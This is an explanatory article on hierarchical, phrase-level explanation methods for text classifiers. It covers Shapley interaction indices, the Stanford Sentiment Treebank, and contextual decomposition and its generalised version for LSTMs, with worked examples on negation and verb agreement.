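# Hierarchical phrase-level explanations of text classifiers

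## Word scores, phrase scores and interactions

A text classifier is a program that assigns text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Hierarchical explanation methods show what led a classifier to its answer on a particular text. They score phrases as well as single words and arrange the scores in a tree, with the words at the bottom and the whole text at the top. Researchers developed most of these methods between 2018 and 2024. The usual alternative, a list with one score per word, leaves out what happens when words combine.

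"Phrase" here means any run of adjacent words, even if it isn't a grammatical phrase. A "word group" is a set of words that need not be adjacent.

### From words to a prediction

A classifier's raw output is one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_C$ into probabilities, $p_j = e^{z_j} / \sum_k e^{z_k}$, so raising the logit for "positive" raises the probability of "positive". Most experiments on phrase explanations use one of three kinds of neural network to produce the logits. All three first replace each word, or piece of a word, with a vector of numbers learned in training.

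A long short-term memory network (LSTM) reads a text from left to right and keeps a running memory, called the cell. *Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018), which introduced the first method for scoring phrases inside an LSTM, gives the memory update at word $t$ as $c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$, where $c_{t-1}$ is the old memory, $g_t$ is the new material, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The gates $f_t$ and $i_t$ hold values between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old memory and the new material, respectively, gets through. Both gates depend on the earlier words as well as the current one, so "good" can enter the memory differently after "not" than at the start of a sentence. A third gate filters the memory into a state vector, and after the last word a weight matrix turns that vector into logits.

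A convolutional neural network (CNN) processes text in short windows of consecutive words. In *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification* (Kim, 2014), each filter multiplies the vectors of 3, 4 or 5 consecutive words by a set of weights, sums the products and passes the result through a nonlinear function. The network slides each filter along the sentence and keeps only its largest value. With 100 filters of each width, this gives 300 numbers, which a final layer turns into class scores. The network can treat "not good" as a unit because both words fit in one window. Words too far apart to share a window affect each other only through the maximum, when a filter's strong match in one place displaces a weaker one elsewhere.

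BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) is a transformer, a network that combines information from all positions in a text. It splits the text into word pieces from a vocabulary of 30,000 and puts a special marker in front. In each of 12 layers (24 in the large version), self-attention updates each position's vector by mixing in the vectors of all positions to its left and right, with weights that depend on the vectors. A single layer of classification weights then converts the marker's final vector into logits. BERT is first trained to fill in masked words in books and Wikipedia, and training on labelled examples then adjusts all its parameters to the task.

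None of the three networks outputs a score for a phrase in the middle of a sentence. An explanation method has to construct one.

### Two words, four logits

Take an invented classifier and the text "not good". Suppose its logit for "positive" depends as follows on which words are present:

| Words present | Logit for "positive" |
|---|---|
| nothing | 0 |
| "not" | −0.5 |
| "good" | 2.0 |
| "not good" | −1.5 |

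Three common scoring rules give "good" different scores, and not all have the same sign. Scoring the word alone against the empty input gives 2.0 − 0 = +2.0. Occlusion subtracts the output with the word masked from the output for the full text, which gives −1.5 − (−0.5) = −1.0. The Shapley value averages the word's effect over all orders in which the words can be added. "Good" adds 2.0 when it comes first and −1.0 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is +0.5.

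| Rule | "not" | "good" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | −0.5 | +2.0 | +1.5 |
| Occlusion | −3.5 | −1.0 | −4.5 |
| Shapley value | −2.0 | +0.5 | −1.5 |

All of these scores are calculated correctly. The first is the effect of "good" on its own, and the second is its effect next to "not". *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (Jin, Wei and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the same point with "not interesting". Occlusion gives "interesting" a negative score because the sentence becomes less negative without it, while Shapley values divide the phrase's score between the two words.

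The interaction is the part of the phrase's score that is not the sum of its parts' scores:

$$-1.5 - (-0.5) - 2.0 = -1.5 + 0.5 - 2.0 = -3.0$$

The interaction of −3.0 is also the difference between the effect of "good" with "not" present (−1.0) and its effect with "not" absent (+2.0). It is the largest effect in the example after the occlusion score of "not", and it shows that the classifier has learned that "not" reverses "good".

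No list of word scores can show the interaction. Consider a second classifier whose logits are −2.0 for "not", +0.5 for "good" and −1.5 for "not good". The word logits add up to the phrase logit, so the interaction is zero, yet the Shapley values are −2.0 and +0.5, the same as the first classifier's. The other two rules have the same limitation. For example, if "not good" had a logit of +1.5 in the original table, the scores of the words taken alone would still be −0.5 and +2.0, but the interaction would be zero. With the empty input fixed at 0, the classifier has three free values on these two words, and two word scores cannot represent all three. Someone who also knows the output for the full text could recover the interaction of −3.0 by subtracting the sum of the words' separate scores from that output (−1.5 − 1.5), but only because there is a single pair. In a longer text, this difference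 combines all the interactions.

Murdoch and colleagues give the example "used to be my favorite", from a Yelp review. "Favorite" is strongly positive, with a coefficient in the 93rd percentile in a simple word-counting model, but four earlier methods of scoring words inside the LSTM rated it neutral or negative. Murdoch and colleagues treat this as a failure of those methods. For occlusion, at least, the rating may simply follow from the arithmetic above, since a strong negative interaction lowers a positive word's occlusion score.

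An interaction score depends partly on the scale used for the classifier's output. Suppose each of two positive words adds 2.0 to the gap between a two-class classifier's logits. The interaction is then zero in logits. The probability of the positive class is 0.50 with neither word, 0.88 with either word alone and 0.98 with both. In probabilities, the interaction is therefore 0.98 − 0.88 − 0.88 + 0.50 = −0.28, purely because probabilities flatten out near 1.

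The other choice is how to define "absent." A trained network takes a full text as input, so a filler has to replace whatever is removed. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, distinguish a fixed filler, such as a vector of zeros or a padding symbol, from fillers drawn at random from a distribution of words. A fixed filler takes little compute, but it can produce inputs unlike anything in the training data, and the network may behave erratically on them. The −3.0 would then partly reflect the filler.

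### The Shapley value and the Shapley interaction index

For longer texts, "averaged over orders" needs a formula. The Shapley value comes from the theory of cooperative games, where, as Hart (2008) recounts in *Shapley Value*, Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a way to assess a player's prospects. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". For a classifier the players are the words. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ words, and let $v(T)$ be the logit when only the words in $T$ are present, minus the logit for the empty input. Writing $t$ for the number of words in $T$, the Shapley value of word $i$ is

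$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{t!\,(n-t-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T)\big].$$

The bracket is what word $i$ adds to the words already present. The fraction is the share of the $n!$ orders in which exactly the words of $T$ come before $i$.

Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) show in *Explainable AI for Trees* that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of feature scores, only the Shapley value meets three conditions, which is a good argument for preferring it to other word scores. The conditions are that the scores add up to the output (relative to the baseline), a feature with no effect gets zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that its contribution rises or stays the same. They also point out that a single number per feature mixes the feature's own effect with its interactions. In the two-word example, each Shapley value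 is the word's score on its own plus half the interaction: 2.0 − 1.5 = +0.5 for "good" and −0.5 − 1.5 = −2.0 for "not".

To separate the two, Lundberg and colleagues turn to another quantity from game theory, the Shapley interaction index. For a pair of words it is

$$I_{ij} = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{t!\,(n-t-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\big[v(T \cup \{i,j\}) - v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\}) + v(T)\big].$$

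The bracket repeats the "not good" calculation with the words of $T$ also present, and the weights average the result over every possible $T$. With only two words, $T$ must be empty, and the index is −3.0. Lundberg and colleagues arrange the results in a square matrix and split each interaction equally between the two words. In this example, the diagonal entries are −0.5 and +2.0, and the other two entries are −1.5 each.

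Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal, in *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices*, trace the pairwise index to Guillermo Owen. Murofushi and Soneda rediscovered it twenty years later, and Michel Grabisch extended it to groups of any size. For a group $S$ of $s$ words the index is

$$I(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus S} \frac{t!\,(n-t-s)!}{(n-s+1)!} \sum_{L \subseteq S} (-1)^{s-|L|}\, v(T \cup L),$$

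which reduces to the Shapley value when $s = 1$ and to the pairwise formula when $s = 2$. Roubens and Grabisch (1999), in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, derived it from axioms, much as others had done for the Shapley value itself.

A positive index means that the parts do more together than separately, and a negative index means that they do less. A negative value can come from reversal, as in "not good", or from redundancy, as with two synonyms of praise when the second adds little to the first, and the value alone does not distinguish the two. For three or more words, Fujimoto and colleagues warn that an index of zero rules out only a simultaneous interaction of the whole group, and pairs inside it may still interact. A player can also be a phrase, because game theorists can merge several players into one. A method can therefore treat "not good" as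 one player and the rest of a clause as another, and compute the pairwise index between them.

### Why the scores go into a tree

Reporting the index for every group of words would lose nothing, because Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens prove in *Equivalent Representations of Set Functions* that the indices of all groups together carry the same information as $v$. But $n$ words form $2^n$ groups, counting the empty one. The standard film-review sentences average 19 words by Kim's count, and 19 words form 524,288 groups. Keeping only runs of adjacent words reduces the number to $n(n+1)/2$, or 190 for 19 words, which is still far too many to read.

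A binary tree for a text of $n$ words shows $2n - 1$ groups: the $n$ single words and the $n - 1$ larger groups formed by joining two parts at a time until the whole text is one group. A 19-word text therefore has 37 scores. Each of its 18 joins also has an interaction, which is the joined group's score minus the sum of its two parts' scores. For "not good", the tree shows −0.5 for "not", +2.0 for "good" and −1.5 for the phrase, so the interaction is −1.5 − (−0.5 + 2.0) = −3.0.

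*Supervised sentiment analysis*, a set of Stanford lecture slides by Potts, gives a longer example. A classifier labels every node of a grammatical tree from 0 (very negative) to 4 (very positive). In "They said it would be great; they were wrong", "great" gets 4 and the whole text gets 1. Replacing "wrong" with "right" leaves "great" at 4 but raises the whole only to 2 (neutral), which looks like a mistake. Readers can use the tree to look for the point where combining phrases produced the error.

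That classifier is a recursive network, which follows a grammatical tree and computes a label at every node as part of classifying the sentence. Anyone explaining an LSTM, a CNN or BERT this way has to choose both the tree and the scores. A 19-word sentence has 477,638,700 possible binary trees even when only neighbours may join, and each tree leaves out most of the sentence's 190 contiguous phrases.

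### The Stanford Sentiment Treebank

*Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (Socher, Perelygin and colleagues, 2013) introduced both the recursive network and the standard test data for phrase explanations, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST). The SST contains film-review sentences with a human sentiment rating for every phrase in each sentence's parse tree. Its sentences come from 10,662 snippets that Bo Pang and Lillian Lee had gathered from Rotten Tomatoes, half positive and half negative. Socher and colleagues dropped 57 foreign-language reviews and ran the rest through a parser, which split some snippets into several sentences. This produced 11,855 sentences containing 215,154 distinct phrases.

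The accompanying *Supplementary Material*, by Socher, Perelygin and colleagues, describes the rating procedure. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, rated ten randomly chosen phrases at a time, using a slider for each. The slider had 25 positions from "very negative" to "very positive" and began at neutral. Three people rated each phrase. The average variance was 9.7, a typical spread of about three slider steps, so the ratings are imprecise. They also record the sentiment readers perceived, which may differ from what the reviewer meant. For example, Rotten Tomatoes had marked a snippet comparing a film to "swallowing a Communion wafer without the wine" as positive because the full review gave the film three stars out of five.

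Socher and colleagues collected phrase ratings because labels for whole sentences gave a network too little to learn composition from. Their recursive network correctly classified 79.8% of test sentences as positive or negative when trained only on sentence labels, and 85.4% when trained on all the phrases. They also took 21 positive and 21 negative sentences from the development set, adapted them to make them easy to negate, and paired each with its negation. A model that counts words and word pairs reversed its prediction for only 19% of the negated positive sentences, compared with 71% for the recursive network. Negating a negative sentence has a milder effect. In "It's definitely not dull", for example, the network labels both "not" and "dull" negative but the whole sentence neutral.

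Researchers who explain classifiers used SST for its phrase ratings. Most sentiment data has one label per text, which gives nothing to compare a phrase score with. SST has human ratings for both "good" and "not good", so researchers can correlate the scores a method extracts from a network with people's ratings of the same phrases. Murdoch and colleagues also used the phrase labels to find negations on which to test their scores. SST was already a common benchmark for classifiers, usually in a two-class version without neutral sentences (6,920 for training, 872 for development and 1,821 for testing). On this version, Kim's best CNN reached 88.1% accuracy in 2014, and Devlin and colleagues reported 93.5% for the smaller BERT and 94.9% for the larger in 2018.

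SST has limits as a test of interactions. On the two-class version, Murdoch and colleagues' LSTM scored 87.2%, and a logistic regression that ignores word order and just adds up word weights scored 83.2%. Most SST sentences can therefore be classified correctly without interactions, so an average over the whole set reveals little about the minority where they matter. The ratings also cover only the phrases that the parser produced, at most 37 of the 190 in a 19-word sentence. The raters saw each phrase without its sentence, so their ratings are much more like the score of "good" alone, +2.0, than its score beside "not".

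## Contextual decomposition: scoring a phrase inside an LSTM

Murdoch and colleagues introduced contextual decomposition in 2018 to score a phrase without changing the text. Occlusion, by comparison, scores a word by changing the text and running the classifier again. At each word in the sentence, contextual decomposition splits every number in the LSTM's memory into a part that comes from the chosen phrase and a part that comes from everything else. The phrase's score is its part of the final logit. A phrase can be one word or several, so "not", "good" and "not good" each get a score within the same sentence, and the interaction between "not" and "good" can be calculated from those three scores.

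### Cell decomposition, the forerunner

Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, had already split the memory by word. Applying the update $c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$ repeatedly, from the first word to the last word $T$, turns the final memory into a sum with one term per word:

$$c_T = \sum_{j=1}^{T} e_j, \qquad e_j = f_{j+1} \odot \dots \odot f_T \odot i_j \odot g_j.$$

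Each term is what the network added to memory at word $j$, scaled down by every later forget gate. Because the logit depends on the tanh of the memory, Murdoch and Szlam's cell decomposition adds the terms one at a time in reading order and credits each word with the resulting change in the logit.

They used the scores to find phrases that consistently pushed the LSTM towards one class, such as "riveting documentary" and "worst film of the year". They then built a classifier that finds the highest-ranked of these phrases in a text and returns its class. It reached 76.2% accuracy on SST and 86.5% on Yelp reviews, compared with 87.3% and 95.3% for the LSTM. Many of its errors occur because it ignores the context around a phrase. It classified one negative review as positive because of the words "is a great", although the reviewer was praising the film's subject and complaining that Hollywood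 had squandered it.

Cell decomposition cannot separate a word's own contribution from its interactions with earlier words, because the input gate $i_j$ and the new material $g_j$ both depend on those earlier words. When "good" follows "not", for example, the term for "good" includes some of the effect of "not".

### Splitting the state in two

The equations for the three gates and the new material show where the words mix:

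$$
\begin{aligned}
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + V_f h_{t-1} + b_f) \\
i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + V_i h_{t-1} + b_i) \\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + V_o h_{t-1} + b_o) \\
g_t &= \tanh(W_g x_t + V_g h_{t-1} + b_g)
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $x_t$ is the vector for word $t$, $h_{t-1}$ is the state after the previous word, and $W$ and $V$ are weight matrices. The network adds the same biases $b$ for every input. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ keeps the gates between 0 and 1, and tanh keeps the new material between −1 and 1. The memory $c_t$ follows the update given above, the state is $h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$, and the logits are $W h_T$, where $W$ is the final weight matrix.

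For a chosen phrase, contextual decomposition writes both the state and the memory as sums:

$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t, \qquad c_t = \beta^c_t + \gamma^c_t.$$

The $\beta$ part comes from the phrase alone, and the $\gamma$ part holds everything else, including what the phrase and its context produce jointly. Both parts start at zero, and the method updates them at every word. After the last word, $W h_T = W\beta_T + W\gamma_T$, and $W\beta_T$ is the phrase score, with one value per class. For a two-class model, Murdoch and colleagues plot the difference between the two values.

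The two parts always add up to the network's actual logit, because every term goes to one part or the other. They would add up even if some terms went to the wrong part, so whether the split is right depends on the two rules that assign the terms. One rule divides the output of a nonlinear function among its inputs, and the other assigns the products in the memory update.

### Dividing up a tanh

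Suppose the phrase contributes 1 to the input of a tanh and the context contributes −2. The output is tanh(−1) = −0.762, but tanh(1) + tanh(−2) = −0.202, so applying the function to each input separately gives the wrong total. Murdoch and colleagues instead add the inputs one at a time, record how much each changes the output, and average these changes over the possible orders.

| Order | Share of 1 | Share of −2 |
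|---|---|---|
| 1 first | tanh(1) − tanh(0) = 0.762 | tanh(−1) − tanh(1) = −1.523 |
| −2 first | tanh(−1) − tanh(−2) = 0.202 | tanh(−2) − tanh(0) = −0.964 |
| Average | 0.482 | −1.244 |

The average shares add up to −0.762, as they should. For inputs $y_1, \dots, y_N$ the general formula is

$$L_{\tanh}(y_k) = \frac{1}{N!} \sum_{\pi} \Big[\tanh\big(S_\pi(k) + y_k\big) - \tanh\big(S_\pi(k)\big)\Big],$$

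where $\pi$ runs over the orders and $S_\pi(k)$ is the sum of the inputs that come before $y_k$ in order $\pi$. This is the Shapley value for a very small game, in which the players are the inputs to one tanh and an absent player counts as zero. A function inside the LSTM has at most four such inputs, so there are never more than 24 orders and the calculation is exact. The gates use the same procedure with the sigmoid.

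Cell decomposition could use a single order because words come in a sequence. The inputs here (the phrase so far, the context so far, the current word and the bias) have no natural order, so contextual decomposition averages over different orders. Murdoch and colleagues included only the orders in which the bias comes first, because this improved their results.

An input's share still depends on the other inputs. In the example, 1 gets a share of 0.482 beside −2 but would get 0.762 on its own. $\beta$ therefore partly reflects the context, which later methods address by sampling different surrounding words.

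### Which products go to the phrase

Once each gate is a sum of shares, the products in the memory update expand into products of shares. A product goes to $\beta$ if both factors come from the phrase, or if one comes from the phrase and the other from a bias. Any product with a factor from the context goes to $\gamma$. The product of two biases also goes to $\gamma$, because otherwise even an empty phrase would build up a score. When the LSTM reads a word outside the phrase, that word counts as context.

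An invented example with a single memory cell shows the effect. The LSTM has read "not" and is now reading "good". The shares of its input gate are 0.2 from "good", 0.1 from "not" and 0.5 from the bias, so the gate is at 0.8. The shares of the new material are 0.7 from "good", −1.2 from "not" and 0.1 from the bias, for a total of −0.4. The LSTM adds 0.8 × −0.4 = −0.32 to the cell, which expands into nine products:

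| Share of the input gate | × "good" (0.7) | × "not" (−1.2) | × bias (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "good" (0.2) | 0.14 | −0.24 | 0.02 |
| "not" (0.1) | 0.07 | −0.12 | 0.01 |
| bias (0.5) | 0.35 | −0.60 | 0.05 |

When the chosen phrase is "good", its part is 0.14 + 0.02 + 0.35 = 0.51, and the remaining −0.83 goes to $\gamma$. "Good" therefore makes a positive contribution even though the cell's value decreased. When the phrase is "not", its part is −0.12 + 0.01 − 0.60 = −0.71. When the phrase is "not good", its part is −0.37, the sum of every term except the product of the two biases.

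The interaction at this step is −0.37 − 0.51 + 0.71 = −0.17, which is the sum of the two products that mix the words, −0.24 and 0.07. The score for the whole phrase includes these products, but the separate scores for "not" and "good" leave them out. In a real LSTM, the forget gate and the nonlinear functions add further interactions.

The forget gate follows the same rule. At each later word, the product of $\beta^c$ with the gate's phrase and bias shares stays in $\beta^c$, and its product with the context's share goes to $\gamma$. So if a later word makes the network retain "good" for longer, the extra amount counts as context.

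Unlike the other gates, the output gate is not split. Murdoch and colleagues divide $\tanh(c_t)$ between $\beta^c_t$ and $\gamma^c_t$ but multiply both shares by the whole of $o_t$. They found that splitting $o_t$ as well did not improve the results. Keeping it whole lets more of the context affect the phrase's score, since $o_t$ depends on every word read so far.

Each phrase needs its own pass through the LSTM. Scoring all 190 phrases of a 19-word sentence takes 190 passes.

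### Tests against word weights and phrase labels

Murdoch and colleagues tested the scores on one LSTM for SST and another for Yelp reviews. The Yelp data has 560,000 training reviews, which average 160 words. Reviews with four or five stars count as positive, and those with one or two count as negative. The Yelp LSTM misclassified 4.6% of the test reviews. To save computation, they explained only Yelp reviews of up to 40 words.

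Murdoch and colleagues compared contextual decomposition with cell decomposition, occlusion (which they call leave-one-out) and two methods based on gradients. Gradient times input measures how quickly the output changes as a word's vector changes, and multiplies this by the vector. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one. Of these four methods, only occlusion scores phrases directly, so for the others they summed the scores of the words in each phrase.

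In one test, they correlated each method's word scores with the word weights of a logistic regression. In another, they looked for SST reviews containing a phrase with the opposite sentiment to the whole review, between one third and two thirds of its length. One such review opens by calling the actress Robin Tunney easy to love and ends by complaining about her choice of films. They measured how well each method's scores separated the positive phrases from the negative ones using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which is 0 for no separation and 1 for complete separation.

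| Method | Word correlation, SST | Word correlation, Yelp | Separation of long phrases, SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.375 | 0.336 | 0.61 |
| Occlusion | 0.510 | 0.358 | 0.58 |
| Cell decomposition | 0.490 | 0.560 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.724 | 0.471 | 0.33 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.758 | 0.520 | 0.74 |

Contextual decomposition came first on SST in both tests and second on Yelp, behind cell decomposition. Cell decomposition did well on single words, but on long phrases it tended to score the negative ones higher than the positive ones. Integrated gradients gave 87% of the positive phrases a negative score.

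For a third test, Murdoch and colleagues searched the Yelp reviews for phrases like "used to be my favorite", in which contextual decomposition rates "my favorite" strongly positive and "used to be" strongly negative. They selected phrases of up to five words that had a strong sentiment and contained a shorter phrase with a strong opposite sentiment. A sentiment counted as strong if its absolute score from a logistic regression on short word sequences passed a threshold of 1.5. Contextual decomposition gave the positive and negative inner phrases clearly separate score distributions, while the distributions were almost the same under the four older methods.

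All three tests favour a method that ignores context. The logistic regression gives "favorite" the same weight in every review, and the SST raters saw each phrase without its sentence. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, object to both comparisons because an LSTM can take the surrounding words into account. The results show that contextual decomposition gives "favorite" roughly its usual sentiment inside a negative phrase, but not that the other methods misreport the LSTM. A negative occlusion score for "favorite" can be correct, as it was for "good" in "not good". Jumelet (2024), in *Finding Structure in Language Models*, notes more generally that an explanation can seem plausible to a person even though the model relied on different cues.

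### Negation

The negation experiment is more informative because it tests the interaction itself. SST's trees divide every phrase of two or more words into two parts. Murdoch and colleagues searched the training set for phrases of fewer than ten words with a negation word among the first two words of the first part and a positive or negative label on the second part. The negation words were "not", "n't", "lacks", "nobody", "nor", "nothing", "neither", "never", "none", "nowhere" and "remotely". Because the labels are noisy, they also accepted phrases that were non-neutral as a whole and whose second part merely contained a non-neutral phrase.

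The human label of the whole phrase set the direction. "Isn't a bad film" is a positive negation, and "isn't very interesting" is a negative one. For each phrase they computed

$$\text{interaction} = s(\text{whole phrase}) - s(\text{negator}) - s(\text{negated phrase}),$$

where $s$ is the contextual decomposition score. They computed the same quantity with occlusion, the only other method in the comparison that can produce it. The other three obtain phrase scores by adding up word scores, so their interactions are always zero.

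With contextual decomposition, the interactions for positive and negative negations formed two clearly separate groups. Both groups lay towards the outer edges of the distribution of all interactions in phrases of fewer than five words, so negation was among the strongest interactions in those phrases. With occlusion, the two groups overlapped noticeably around zero. Murdoch and colleagues plot these distributions but give no error rate.

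They also took the vector $\beta_T$, before the last layer turns it into a score, and averaged it for each word and two-part interaction over the training and validation sets. They then looked for the most similar averaged vectors. The nearest neighbours of "not bad" included "never dull" and "never fails", and those of "not entertaining" included "not funny" and "not engaging". "Bad" was close to "dull" and "awful". These are selected examples, but they suggest that the phrase part represents what the negator and the negated word mean together.

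The experiment shows that this LSTM does more than add up separate effects for "not" and "interesting". Its memory updates contain products of the two, and those products push the logit toward the human label. Because the phrases came from the training set, the experiment doesn't show how well the LSTM handles negations it has not seen. A positive interaction for "not bad" means only that the LSTM rates the phrase higher than its parts would suggest, so the phrase's overall score may still be negative.

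In another LSTM trained on SST, negators hardly reversed the sentiment of negative words at all. When Arras and colleagues paired negators with negative words, their five-class network classified 81% of the pairs as negative, 18% as very negative and 1% as neutral. With positive words, it classified 60% of the pairs as negative, 26% as neutral and 14% as positive.

### How far to trust the split

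Arras and colleagues also ran a test in which the correct scores were known. They trained LSTMs with a single memory cell on sequences of numbers, two of which the network had to add or subtract while ignoring the rest. A correct explanation scores each of the two numbers in proportion to its value, with the sign reversed for the second number in a subtraction. Across 50 networks trained to add, contextual decomposition's scores had correlations above 0.999 with both numbers. Across 50 trained to subtract, the correlations should have been +1 and −1 but averaged −0.26 and −0.50, and only about half of the total score fell on the two numbers that mattered. Gradient times input worked on both tasks, with correlations of 0.98 and −0.99 on subtraction.

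The difference arises because an LSTM uses its gates to track which number came first, which matters for subtraction but not for addition. Arras and colleagues suggest that the gates saturate, sitting so close to 0 or 1 that the shares become inaccurate. This is a serious problem for a method meant mainly to explain interactions, since negation also depends on gates and word order. However, a one-cell network may rely on saturated gates more than the 168-dimensional LSTM that Murdoch and colleagues used for SST, so the failure may not fully carry over to the larger model.

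The word scores did better on real sentences. Arras and colleagues removed up to three of the highest-scored words from sentences that their LSTM had classified correctly. The loss of accuracy was 92 when contextual decomposition chose the words, on a scale where random choice is 0 and probability-based occlusion is 100. This test only checks whether the method finds influential words, so it provides little evidence about interactions.

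Some evidence that the interactions reflect structure comes from language models, which predict the next word of a text. Saphra and Lopez (2020), in *LSTMs Compose—and Learn—Bottom-Up*, used contextual decomposition to measure the interaction between two words, $A$ and $B$, as a fraction of their joint contribution to the LSTM's state:

$$\frac{\lVert h_{A \cup B} - (h_A + h_B) \rVert}{\lVert h_{A \cup B} \rVert}.$$

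Words that are close together in a sentence interact more, so Saphra and Lopez compared pairs the same number of words apart. In these pairs, the interaction was generally larger when the words were closer in the sentence's grammatical structure. The LSTM was not trained on parse trees, so the measure detected something the network had learned from text. The experiment also shows that the recursion works for non-adjacent words, although Jumelet and Zuidema later described this and other interaction methods based on contextual decomposition as limited to contiguous groups.

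Saphra and Lopez found that the two parts added up to the network's logits with an average relative error below 0.00001. They point out that this check doesn't measure the more important error, which comes from how the method divides credit between the phrase and its interactions with the context.

Showing how an LSTM carries out negation would take a different kind of experiment. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, ran one on a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a close relative of the LSTM, trained on Yelp reviews. The position of the GRU's state along a line represents the sentiment of the text so far. Words such as "good" and "awful" move the state along this line. "Not" and "extremely" push it off the line, which changes the effect of the words that follow, and the state gradually returns over the next 5 to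 10 words. Two directions accounted for 96.2% of the variation in these pushes.

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo then removed those two directions from the state at every step. The GRU still added up the sentiment of individual words but no longer adjusted it for modifiers such as "not". They also gave a plain word-counting model a set of modifiers whose effects fade in the same way, plus adjustments for the start and end of a review. These additions raised its accuracy from 93.57% to 95.63%, close to the GRU's 95.84%. Removing the directions showed that the GRU relies on them to handle modifiers. Contextual decomposition doesn't alter the network, so a negative interaction for "not good" shows that the two words combine, but not how the network combines them or whether its predictions depend on that combination. It does, however, score each phrase in each sentence, which is necessary for building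 a tree.

### Generalised contextual decomposition

Assigning every product that involves the context to $\gamma$ is a choice, and *Analysing Neural Language Models* (Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes, 2019) replaces this rule with a set of options. The paper studies a two-layer LSTM language model trained on Wikipedia text. In "The boys near the car greet", the subject "boys" determines that the verb should be "greet" and not "greets", but the words in between determine when the model has to use that information. If every product of subject and context goes to $\gamma$, the subject's score leaves out some of its contribution.

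Their generalised contextual decomposition therefore assigns a product to the phrase when the phrase supplies the value being gated and the context only influences the gate. When the roles are reversed, the product stays with the context. The product of two biases also goes to the phrase while the LSTM is reading one of the phrase's words, a rule that Jumelet and colleagues took from a later version of the original method. In the single-cell example above, the part assigned to "good" would gain 0.07 and 0.05, rising from 0.51 to 0.63.

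They also averaged over all orders when dividing up the nonlinear functions. They argue that putting the bias first gives it too large a share, because its share then doesn't depend on the size of the other inputs. Finally, they split the output gate as well.

Choosing the products freely lets us estimate what the model would predict from one source alone. Jumelet and colleagues kept only the subject's part of the logits, or only the part due to the biases and the starting state, and checked whether the correct verb form still scored higher. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for sentences like "The boys near the car greet", where the noun between subject and verb can mislead the model.

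| Subject, noun in between | Full model | Subject only | Biases only | Subject without biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular, singular | 99.2 | 93.0 | 99.8 | 72.7 |
| Singular, plural | 87.2 | 90.3 | 98.8 | 60.5 |
| Plural, singular | 92.0 | 100 | 0.0 | 100 |
| Plural, plural | 99.0 | 100 | 7.0 | 99.8 |

The biases alone almost always favour the singular verb. A plural subject overrides this default, and keeping only its contribution raises accuracy from 92.0% to 100% when the other noun is singular. A singular subject matters less, since the model would predict the singular anyway. Jumelet and colleagues call this default reasoning, meaning that the model predicts the singular unless the text contains evidence for the plural. A list of word scores would not show this, because the default comes from the model's weights and not from any word.

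Frequency in the training text doesn't explain the default, because the plural forms of the tested verbs were more than five times as common as the singular ones.

For gender, the test sentences had the form "The father likes the woman, because he/she", with 500 sentences for each combination of male and female nouns. The model linked "she" to the female noun and "he" to the male one, but its default was male. When both nouns were female, the full model preferred "he" in only 1.2% of cases. With only the subject's contribution and the output layer's bias, it preferred "he" in 77.2%. Without that bias, the figure fell to 0.8%. The female subject therefore favored "she", but its contribution alone often didn't outweigh the output layer's bias toward "he". When Jumelet and colleagues replaced the two female nouns with stereotypically female jobs, such as nurse, the full model preferred "he"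 in 84.6% of cases. Here the default was also the more common form, since "he" appeared nearly four times as often as "she" in the training text.

Some of these numbers depend heavily on how the method treats biases. Jumelet and colleagues originally put the bias first, as Murdoch and colleagues did, and noticed the effect only after peer review. For singular subjects followed by a plural noun, with the same network and sentences, the subject without biases gave the correct verb in 60.5% of cases when they averaged over all orders, but in only 14.3% when the bias came first. The singular default held under both treatments, which makes it more credible than any single percentage.

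*Attention vs non-attention for a Shapley-based explanation method* (Kersten, Jumelet and colleagues, 2021) applied the generalised version to English and Dutch language models, including recurrent networks with an added attention layer. It tested whether a subject contributed more to the verb form that agrees with it than to the other form. For English sentences with a singular noun between a plural subject and its verb, the network with attention gave the correct verb form a higher probability in 82.5% of cases, but the subject contributed more to the correct form in only 8.8%. For the LSTM without attention, the figures were 93.3% and 54.6%.

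This fits poorly with default reasoning, because if the singular is the default, a plural subject should be the main evidence for a plural verb. Kersten and colleagues leave the cause open. The networks may identify the plural in a way that the subject's score doesn't capture, or the method may assign credit incorrectly. The accuracy figures are compatible with both explanations.

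## Agglomerative contextual decomposition: growing a tree from phrase scores

Contextual decomposition can score all 190 phrases of a 19-word sentence, but someone still has to choose which to look at. Singh, Murdoch and Yu automated that choice in *Hierarchical Interpretations for Neural Network Predictions* (2018). Their method, agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), starts from single words, extends selected phrases one word at a time and displays the result as a tree with a score for each group. They describe it as the first method to use a hierarchy to explain individual predictions of a neural network. They also extended the scoring rules from LSTMs to other kinds of network.

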